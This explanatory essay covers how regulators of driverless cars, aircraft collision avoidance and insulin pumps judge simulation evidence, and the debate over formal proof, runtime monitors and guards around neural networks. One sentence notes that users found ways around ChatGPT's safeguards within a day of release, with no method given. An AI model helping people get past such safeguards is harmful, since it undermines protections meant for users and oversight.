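Regulators usually have to approve a system before it has an operating record, so they must decide how far to trust simulated results. They do this through credibility assessment, a review of whether a simulator is good enough for one stated purpose. The rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices differ in how much real testing they require alongside the simulation, and in who checks the simulator.

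### The foam that hit Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula fitted to tests in which projectiles hit the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test projectiles.

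Crater predicted that the foam might have gone through a tile. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had tended to overestimate damage in the past. The shuttle broke apart on re-entry and all seven astronauts died. The board concluded that the foam had broken a panel on the wing's leading edge, which is not made of tile. Because Crater was used so far outside its test data, the engineers had no sound basis for either believing its prediction or dismissing it.

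NASA first published its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008. It rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the qualifications of the people involved. Each project chooses which ratings are good enough for the decision it has to make.

### From a stated use to a validated range

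The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), address much the same topics. Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a simulator to show that its car stops for pedestrians on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. By stating this use first, the manufacturer can work out that the simulator needs accurate brakes, tyres and images of pedestrians but can leave out motorway junctions.

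The manufacturer then verifies the simulator, which means checking that it solves its own equations correctly. This includes looking for programming errors and estimating numerical errors, such as those from advancing the simulation in time steps. Prebet and colleagues found a case where long time steps turned near misses into crashes.

Validation compares the simulator with measurements. If the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h, it stops in 12.1 m. Suppose the real car takes between 12.4 and 13.2 m in 20 tests. The simulator underestimates the stopping distance by up to 1.1 m. A sensitivity analysis, which the regulation also requires, varies the simulator's settings to find which ones affect the results most. In this example, reducing the grip by a tenth lengthens the stop by 1.3 m, so a small error in the assumed grip could explain the whole difference.

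The manufacturer next has to allow for the remaining uncertainty, which it could do by counting a simulated run as failed if the car stops less than 1.1 m from the pedestrian. That margin may still be too small, because there is about a one in 21 chance that a 21st test would be worse than all 20 so far.

These results do not extend to higher speeds. At 100 km/h the simulated stopping distance is 48 m, and the same proportional error would be 4.6 m, before accounting for brake heating. The manufacturer has to run more tests at that speed or stop using the simulator for it. Under the regulation, the outcome of the credibility assessment defines the "envelope" in which the tool may support the approval. But another paragraph calls for enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way outside the range they cover. No set of tests can guarantee this without further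 assumptions, such as the smoothness assumption behind simulation-gap functions.

A speed of 100 km/h is clearly outside a validated range that ends at 50 km/h, but it is much less clear whether a simulated street at dusk is within the range of a few thousand validated images. The procedure therefore works better for brakes and tyres than for the inputs of a perception network.

### Driverless vehicles in the European Union

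Regulation 2022/1426 is in force in a version dated 24 March 2026. It covers driverless vehicles that serve a predefined area, travel a fixed route between two hubs, or park themselves in a car park. An amendment by the European Commission (2026) revised the manufacturer's duties regarding its suppliers' safety management, among other changes.

The manufacturer must show that the system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each relevant scenario. The regulation combines five kinds of evidence.

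| Evidence | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Audit | a certified safety management system, renewed at least every three years, and a hazard analysis that the approval authority spot-checks |
| Virtual tests | allowed, especially for scenarios that are difficult on a track, if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible |
| Track tests | a list of scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h or a vehicle cutting in |
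| Road tests | a check of the vehicle's overall behaviour in real traffic, including whether it obeys traffic rules |
| In-service reports | immediate notice of serious crashes, reports on some other events within a month, and a yearly report |

Simulation may not replace the listed physical tests. These tests catch obvious faults but provide little evidence about rare ones. In one of them, a vehicle ahead brakes at 6 m/s² or more until it stops. Prebet and colleagues' first highway network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs behind a hard-braking car, so it would probably have failed such a test. Their retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 runs and would probably have passed, although the verifier found 11,059 regions in which the network broke the safety rule.

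The regulation gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the counting rule, supporting this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours without a death. Track tests cannot provide nearly that many hours, so the manufacturer's case for overall safety has to depend largely on simulation and its assumptions.

The manufacturer itself validates the simulator and describes the results in a "simulation handbook". It also sets the limit on how far simulated and measured results may differ, and must justify that limit for the purpose of the test. The approval authority must assess the documents and may also run physical tests of the simulation tool. An authority that only reads the handbook depends on the manufacturer's choice of validation tests. A test that looks safe in simulation can still fail on the track, as happened in Fremont and colleagues' experiment.

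The text is also unclear about whether the authority may question the competence of the manufacturer's simulation team. Read literally, one sentence forbids the authority to replace its own judgement with the manufacturer's. But the sentence before it bases the decision on the manufacturer's account of its quality procedures, which suggests that the drafters may have meant to forbid the authority to replace the manufacturer's judgement with its own. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published an interpretation of the regulation with an appendix on assessing simulators.

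Two other requirements address problems described earlier. If a simulator includes random variation, the manufacturer has to measure how much its results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly, which would help engineers investigate flaky tests. The manufacturer also has to show in its yearly report that the vehicles' safety in service is consistent with the assessment made before approval. This comparison could reveal an inaccurate simulator, although for deaths it would again take many millions of hours of operation.

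### The new UN rules

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet in force, but one of the officials responsible expects them to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

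The forum adopted the same requirements under two agreements. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China, which are not parties to that agreement, voted for the requirements as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a 1998 agreement that does not include mutual recognition. The American regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

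Like the European regulation, the UN rules combine an audited safety management system with virtual, track and road tests and with monitoring after release. They also require a safety case. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the drafts as relying more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This approach suits systems that encounter more situations than any list of tests could cover, but the outcome then depends on how well an authority can judge a manufacturer's argument.

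The rules include credibility criteria for virtual tests. An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have required manufacturers to document each simulator's scope and limitations. The UN's existing regulation on driver-assistance systems also has an annex on simulator credibility, according to the table of contents from UNECE, the UN commission responsible.

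Much of the detail is still undecided. National experts first met on 15 October 2026 to discuss how to apply the rules. A British paper that GlobalAutoRegs lists for that month points out that some requirements have no matching instructions for assessing them. Another British paper suggests requirements for what a vehicle should do when it does not get the remote help it expects. The school-bus incident in Austin raised the related problem of incorrect remote help.

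Japan has asked how the rules should treat "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network handles the whole driving task. In its paper, Japan points out that it is hard to see why such a network made a decision and to find the cause of an accident. A simulator can help find the cause by replaying the crash with small changes, if the replay is accurate enough to reproduce the network's mistake.

Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the unresolved questions include how much credibility to require, how large the safety margins should be, and what qualifications the authorities need. Qualifications matter because an authority without simulation experts can do little more than check that the handbook is complete.

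### How ACAS X gained approval

The approval of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, is the best precedent for using simulation alongside real tests. For 15 months, the developers of ACAS X alternated between simulating encounters and adjusting the avoidance logic, according to a 2025 review by Katz and colleagues. They reported the results to committees of RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European organisations that write standards for aircraft electronics. The committees included regulators, manufacturers, pilots and air traffic controllers. Other groups often ran their own evaluations of such systems.

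During development, test pilots flew 279 scripted encounters, and the developers used the data to check and update the simulator and to find problems with the alerts. Unlike the simulations, these flights could not show how often the system prevents collisions, because the pilots had to keep a safe separation throughout. Even 279 random encounters without a failure would only have bounded the failure rate at about one in 93.

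Airline pilots then used the system in ordinary operation across the United States for nine months. These flights showed that the traffic alerts and the software that tracks other aircraft needed changes. The scripted flights and simulations had not settled these points, which suggests that each stage supplied evidence the others lacked.

RTCA published the resulting standard as DO-385A, and the FAA's order TSO-C219 describes how to build compliant equipment. The standard includes the avoidance logic as code, so every manufacturer starts from the same logic. Each manufacturer still needs separate approval to install its equipment on a type of aircraft. In service, the equipment broadcasts a message whenever it issues an avoidance advisory, and regulators and researchers collect these messages to look for faults.

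The ACAS X approval process provided a stronger check on the simulator than the European road rules guarantee, because flight data and outside experts could both expose errors. It was also slow and expensive, and it covered one avoidance logic that many manufacturers would share. A company that updates its own driving network every few weeks could not repeat nine months of operational trials for each update. The approval also isn't a precedent for neural networks, because ACAS X uses lookup tables. Katz and colleagues expect machine learning to need new regulatory processes.

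### Proposed aviation rules for machine learning

The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out "learning assurance", a set of steps for showing that a trained network is fit for use. The developer defines the operating conditions, shows that the data represent them, trains the network, and tests both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed requirements for AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, a consultation document with no binding force.

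The proposal focuses on systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. A network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a collision without human approval would be a much harder case.

SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing machine-learning systems in aviation. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The first edition focuses on networks that learn from labelled examples before release and do not change in service. The ACAS Xu networks would fit this description.

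These documents treat simulated data as one possible source of training and test cases, and the developer has to show that the data represent real operation. As in other aircraft certification, the developer would produce the evidence and the authority would review it.

### Virtual patients instead of animals

The FDA, the American medical regulator, set out its approach in the non-binding guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). A company should state the question the simulation is meant to help answer and the simulation's exact role, then judge the risk of relying on it. The risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that is the only evidence for a life-critical claim needs far better validation than one that supports a clinical trial.

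The guidance applies to models based on physics or physiology, not to purely statistical or machine-learning models. For an insulin pump controlled by a neural network, it would cover the simulated patient but not the network.

Automated insulin delivery is the clearest case of a regulator accepting simulation in place of another kind of test. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin. A sensor measures their glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The system is a closed loop because each dose changes the next reading. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death within hours.

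Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator from equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body. Its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) each have different values in the equations. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-dosing algorithms.

This was a reasonable decision because the simulator only had to be better than an animal trial. Tests on a few dogs or pigs reveal little about how children and adults differ in their response to insulin, whereas a developer can quickly test an algorithm on all 300 virtual patients. Human trials still had to follow, so a simulator error alone could not put an untested algorithm on the market. The first version had gaps, particularly in how it represented low blood sugar, and its developers revised it in 2013.

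The FDA accepted a named simulator for a narrow use. The European road rules instead leave each manufacturer to justify its own simulator. Many groups can find faults in a shared simulator, but an algorithm can also overfit to the 300 patients that everyone uses.

Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested a neural network on people in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas*. The network imitated an existing dosing algorithm that requires much more computation, just as the ACAS Xu networks imitated a lookup table. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original algorithm, in random order.

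| | Neural network | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Time with glucose in the target range | 86% | 87% |
| Time with glucose too low (below 70 mg/dL) | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |

Given the same inputs, the network and the original recommended doses that differed by 0.031 units of insulin an hour on average, and the network needed about a sixth as much computation. The trial is good evidence that the network performs like the original in ordinary use, but weak evidence about rare errors, because 15 sessions without a serious event only bound the risk at about 18% per session. The average difference in dose could also hide an occasional large error.

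### Where a mathematical proof counts

Of the three sectors, only aviation gives formal analysis a defined role in approval. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, allows developers to use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. For example, a developer can prove that a function meets its written requirement for all inputs instead of testing it on selected ones. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer.

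This credit is of limited help with a neural network, because a proof that the software applies the weights correctly does not show that the weights produce safe advisories. In a 2023 report, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help with learning assurance, for instance by proving that small input changes do not alter a network's output too much. In EASA's work, proof is thus one possible means of meeting some requirements, but not a compulsory one. The approval steps that Katz and colleagues describe for ACAS X do not include a proof either, although researchers have applied formal methods to the system.

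The European Commission's rules for assessing a driverless vehicle's safety concept and simulator neither require formal analysis nor give credit for it. The methods they list for finding hazards, such as fault trees, are structured reviews by engineers. They mention static code checks, which can involve proof, but only for the simulator, not the driving software. The published outlines of the UN rules list audits, tests and monitoring, but no proof requirement. The FDA's guidance is about whether a model matches reality, which no proof about the model can settle. It does not call for a proof about the device's controller.

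A developer may still submit a proof voluntarily. For an insulin controller, the proof could show that the network never recommends more than a set dose when the glucose reading is low. Current verifiers can often check this kind of property for a network with a handful of numerical inputs, and the proof would address the rare large errors that a trial of 15 people would miss. Under the European road rules, however, a manufacturer that had proved a braking rule for its network would still have to pass the same track tests, and could use the proof only as supporting material in its documentation.

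## The dispute over simulation without formal analysis

Some researchers think regulators should demand more than tests and simulation before approving a system that depends on a neural network. They disagree about what else is needed, and the best-known critics of testing do not want anyone to verify the network.

### Guarding a component that nobody understands

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby note that testing an airliner's software to the required reliability would take over 100,000 years. Regulators certify airliners anyway, because engineers also study the design until they are confident that it contains few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing is then enough. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failure, can expect about another 10n hours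 without failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby would apply this in stages. If a new system will run for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing can support confidence in the system for that year, and the year's record can then support confidence for the next. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects that this exposes the earliest users to the most risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but answer that the risk is tolerable at every stage.

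The 95% has to come from knowing how the system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can know this about a large trained network. They therefore treat the network as untrusted and surround it with simpler components, which they call guards (runtime monitors), that engineers can fully understand. For example, if an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, conventional navigation software can detect when it is about to leave and turn it back, so the safety argument doesn't depend on the network.

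They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which tries to make the network itself reliable through careful training, testing and analysis. They see merit in both, but *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) urges engineers to stop pursuing "Safe AI" and to build systems that "Use AI Safely".

### The case for proof

André Platzer and his colleagues want proof about the controller's behaviour, and their highway study gives good reason to want it. Their retrained network passed every random test in which it followed a hard-braking car, yet the verifier found thousands of regions where it broke the safety rule. A proof that the network obeys the rule would exclude such violations wherever the proof's assumptions hold.

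*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of guarantee to AI systems in general. The paper has 17 authors, including Clark Barrett, who also worked on *Reluplex*. The proposed approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

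Critics of simulation without formal analysis accept that testing can support a claim about a failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same. If a car drives a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, and the estimate may no longer hold. Tests are even less reliable when people are trying to cause a failure. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

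Dalrymple and colleagues also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This example supports the need for theoretical understanding more than the need for formal proof, because a bridge engineer calculates loads from theory but still relies on measured strengths of steel and adds a safety margin.

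### The case for accepting a rate

Developers who rely on simulation can reply that society accepts some machine failures. The international target for aircraft collision avoidance allows up to 18% of the original risk to remain when the other aircraft has no avoidance system, and the European rules for driverless vehicles give an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. To show that a vehicle meets such a target, a developer has to estimate how often the complete vehicle fails in traffic, and nobody has a formal model that covers its cameras, tyres and remote assistants as well as the unpredictable people around it.

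Waymo's record is the best evidence for this position. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers on the same streets, and showing this did not require a theorem about the cars' networks.

Bloomfield and Rushby also define assurance as a justified limit on how often a system fails, such as once in a million demands. But they doubt that the public would accept a modest improvement on human drivers. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and in his view 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that self-driving cars may need to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and testing alone could not show that a car meets that target.

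They also mention the robotaxi company Cruise, which lost its licence to operate in San Francisco after a single accident. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown them under a Cruise car, which dragged them several yards. Cruise's poor response probably contributed to the penalty, so the case is weak evidence about which accident rates people will accept.

A strict safety target can also delay a technology that would save lives. By Diess's figures, a tenfold improvement in safety would save 2,880 lives a year in Germany if driverless cars replaced all human drivers. Those lives would be lost while a regulator waited for proof of a hundredfold improvement.

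### The objections to proof, and the replies

The usual objection to formal guarantees is that they apply to a model, not to the world. Within a year of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of its authors, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The main written critique she addresses is by Andrew Dickson, who uses the Perseverance Mars mission as an example. Engineers had verified that the lander's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. On this view, engineers have to check a formal model against reality, just as they would a simulator.

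Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, a model can bound a temperature below 50 without predicting its exact value. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more.

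Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the safety specification may include probabilities of harm. The reply is correct, because the 2024 paper's definition explicitly allows a limit on the probability of a violation.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds had raised a different objection in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, which was that some of the proposals need science that does not exist, such as a model of how any given DNA sequence would affect the human body. He also dismissed the idea of reasoning about the weights of large networks. Ammann largely agrees about the weights, but says that her approach does not require reasoning about them. Steve Omohundro, one of her 2024 co-authors, explains in a comment on her post that the network would have to supply a proof with each proposed action. A simple program, the gatekeeper, would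 check the proof and block the action if the proof was invalid. The network could then be as large and opaque as its developer liked.

Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, was not persuaded. He complained that advocates talk about well-understood, closed settings when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. He liked the idea of monitoring a system in operation, but said monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. He also wanted to see a working demonstration. Another commenter answered that the paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects were under way.

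The remark about monitoring is unfair. A proof guarantees safety only under its assumptions, so it makes sense to check during operation whether they still hold. His complaint about closed settings is stronger, because city driving depends on what individual people do, and Ammann herself says the approach suits areas with solid science, such as power grids, and not problems of that kind.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to account for human behaviour by listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of it. The braking rule in the highway study treats the car ahead this way. The approach works less well with pedestrians. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can drive no faster than about 19 km/h if it must be able to stop for anyone who might step out 5 m ahead. It would have to slow to this speed for every person standing at the kerb, which few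 passengers or other drivers would accept.

### Rates, and claims that something never happens

Specifying which claim the developer needs resolves part of the disagreement. The ACAS Xu networks prevented more than 99% of collisions in Bak and Tran's simplified simulations of level flight. Bak and Tran also found encounters in which the networks caused a collision. The rate matters most to someone deciding whether the system is better than nothing, while a designer who could still correct the networks would want the counterexamples.

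Measured rates are enough for harms that happen often, such as injury crashes. To show that something happens less than once in a billion hours, a developer needs a reason why it should be that rare, because counting events cannot show it. Bloomfield and Rushby think this reason should come from understanding the guard, and Platzer's group thinks it should come from a proof. These views are compatible, because a proof about a simple guard is one way to understand it.

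### Whether a formal model is easier to check than a simulator

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how much a proof depends on its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the model is wrong at most once in a million steps. The guarantee for an hour of driving is then only 96.5%. To support a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹². If the only evidence were a clean record of comparisons with reality, the counting rule would require about 10¹² steps, or 30 million hours, which is as long as it would take to support the same rate by testing the car itself, without any proof.

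Dickson is therefore right that a proof does not remove the need for real evidence. The advantage of a proof is that a good formal model may rest on only a few assumptions, which engineers can check in other ways. The highway braking rule needs the weakest braking of the car, the strongest braking of the car ahead, the length of a car, and the delay before the next decision. Engineers can measure braking on wet and dry roads, and the physics of tyres limits how hard any car can brake. The proof also still holds if these values err on the safe side. A simulator that must predict what the car will do also needs realistic images and traffic, and an error in either direction can change its result.

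But a model with cautious limits can make the system useless. With both cars at 30 m/s, the earlier limits of 4 m/s² for the car behind and 5 m/s² for the car ahead required a gap of 22.5 m. An engineer might change the limits to 3 and 9 m/s² to allow for worn tyres on the car behind and excellent ones on the car ahead. That would increase the required gap to 100 m, and on a busy highway other cars would keep moving into it. Ammann's own example from biology has the same drawback. A rule that blocks every virus whose proteins could help it enter a human cell would also block some useful gene therapies.

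Hatfield-Dodds considers it absurd to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. The highway study is evidence against this sweeping view, since adding the monitor or shield prevented all the crashes in 1,000 runs and raised the average driving score. However, the car drove in a single lane and had exact measurements of the vehicles around it. Real traffic is much harder to describe with limits that are both true and useful.

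### When a guard relies on the same perception

A guard that checks whether an action is safe needs the positions of other vehicles and people. In a self-driving car, this information usually comes from neural networks that interpret camera, radar and lidar data. If those networks miss a pedestrian, the guard will too, and it will approve driving straight ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this dependence on the networks as the main weakness of guards for such vehicles. They make the same criticism of published safety layers such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which check the car's actions using the main system's model of the road.

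They illustrate the difficulty with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same predicted path would also have failed, while one that treated any object on the road as an obstacle might have braked.

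The pedestrian tests by Fremont and colleagues suggest that a guard that shares the software's perception can still be useful. Five of the six failures on the track came from poor planning or a wrong prediction, and a guard could have caught them if it assumed that the pedestrian might keep walking. In the sixth, which ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for a time, during which a guard using the same data could not have helped. Six failures of one old system are too few to show how common each cause is.

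Platzer's group did not test this weakness, because the simulator gave both the network and the monitor exact positions. Their 1,000 runs without a crash are good evidence for the braking rule but not for a monitor that depends on cameras.

A guard can avoid the problem by using its own simple sensor. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, which can work with radar and conventional software. Engineers can give strong assurance for it in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But it sometimes brakes hard for no good reason, which can cause a rear-end collision, and it covers only some dangers. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current systems help somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at intersections. On the streets where Waymo drives,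 human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 169 front-to-rear ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding another layer between the main system and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an obstruction at the last moment and stop the car abruptly. The added layer, a separate safety system with its own perception network, could notice an unidentified object earlier and change lanes.

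This extra network may make the same mistakes as the main one, and nobody can show by testing that it won't. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but they need the extra network only to reduce how often the emergency brake acts, a much easier claim to support. The argument is sound as long as the emergency brake covers the remaining dangers, but current brakes do not cover side collisions at intersections. A better emergency brake would need to perceive more, probably with a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the problem and call for research into perception that engineers can assure.

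### Whether proofs can reach systems of practical size

Bloomfield and Rushby say that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but not the large ones in a self-driving car. The verification contests support this claim, as does the study by Akinwande and colleagues, in which the largest and most accurate network was by far the hardest to verify.

Proof advocates can avoid this limit on network size by verifying a rule about actions instead of the network. The proof of the highway braking rule holds for any controller that follows the rule, and a monitor can enforce the rule on a network of any size. Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to verifying braking and steering decisions, although the proof still has to cover the surrounding traffic.

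Faster verifiers would not remove the obstacle for perception, because proving that a network detects every pedestrian requires first defining mathematically which images contain one. Dickson argues in his critique that AI has shown more promise in finding proofs than in modelling and specification, where he thinks most of the difficulty lies. Ammann answers that AI tools should soon help people write formal models and specifications much faster. Dickson seems to be right about camera images, because even if a tool wrote many candidate definitions of a pedestrian, someone would still have to decide which is correct.

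### Combining proof, simulation and monitoring

Despite their differences, the two camps recommend similar systems. Bloomfield and Rushby write that analysis should provide more of the evidence as the possible harm increases, with testing and experience used to check the assumptions. Ammann wants a monitor that compares incoming data with the formal model and hands control to a simpler backup when they disagree. For a car following another on a highway, a developer could put these ideas together as follows:

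1. State the conditions, for example that the car can always brake at 4 m/s² or more and that the car ahead never brakes harder than 5 m/s².
2. Prove that the braking rule prevents the car from hitting the one ahead under these conditions, whatever the network does.
3. Measure the brakes and the errors in the distance readings on a track, and widen the limits if necessary.
4. Search in simulation for crashes that the proof rules out, and count how often the monitor has to intervene.
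5. Install a monitor that enforces the rule and also checks whether the conditions still hold.
6. Use data from the road to correct the assumptions.

A simulated crash that the proof rules out is especially informative because it means the simulator violates one of the proof's assumptions or contains an error. In the highway study, such crashes led Prebet and colleagues to an error in how the simulator calculated braking.

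Ammann describes a monitor design called the black-box simplex architecture. The network only has to keep the car in states from which a simple backup controller can still bring it to safety. Before each action, the monitor checks whether the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps, and switches to the backup if not. The proof then has to cover only a few steps ahead, which is far easier than covering an entire drive.

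Data from the road can reveal a false assumption before anyone is hurt. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking lesser safety claims, which they call safety performance indicators. For example, a developer who claims that a car never hits pedestrians might also claim that it stays at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer than that, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably flawed.

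This combination is also better suited to software updates. A crash record describes only the version that produced it, but a proof that assumes nothing about the network's behaviour still applies after retraining, as long as the monitor, the brakes and the perception it relies on have not changed.

It can also make rare failures easier to estimate. Suppose the proof's guarantee holds whenever its conditions are met, but the car leaves those conditions without the monitor noticing once in 10,000 hours, and one in 100 of these departures kills someone. The death rate is then 10⁻⁶ an hour, ten times the European target. Estimating that rate by counting deaths would take many millions of hours of driving, but a fleet would have about 100 such departures in a million hours. Engineers could look for them in the recordings and simulate how each might have ended. The estimate would still depend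 on the simulator and on finding the departures that the monitor missed.

### What the combination leaves uncovered

A monitor may notice too late that the conditions have changed. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 22.5 m apart, and a wet patch reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s². If the front car brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in 90 m. The rear car then has 112.5 m in which to stop but needs 150 m, so it is 37.5 m short. A monitor that measures grip only during braking would detect the change too late to make up that distance, so the car would have to slow down as soon as it started to rain.

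A proof also cannot cover a hazard that nobody thought to specify. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby divide the traditional safety process into eight steps and find only three of them in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying that the system meets them. The proposal does not explicitly include the search for hazards, the check that the requirements cover them all, or the overall safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these steps the hardest and the most likely to go wrong.

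They support this with the record of aviation. They say no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify software against its requirements, even though the industry mostly uses reviews and tests and very little formal proof. The failures came from the requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty airflow-angle sensor. Proving that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crashes. The record is less reassuring for neural networks, because engineers cannot review a network's weights as they review ordinary code.

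Waymo's school-bus violations are a similar case. Proving that a car never hits anything does not show that it waits for a school bus with flashing red lights. A formal model of only the car's software would also have left out the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin incident.

Someone also has to judge whether all this evidence fits together. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a single safety case that combines evidence about the network with evidence about backups, monitoring and human oversight. They acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation. The official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan highlighted another danger, that a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.
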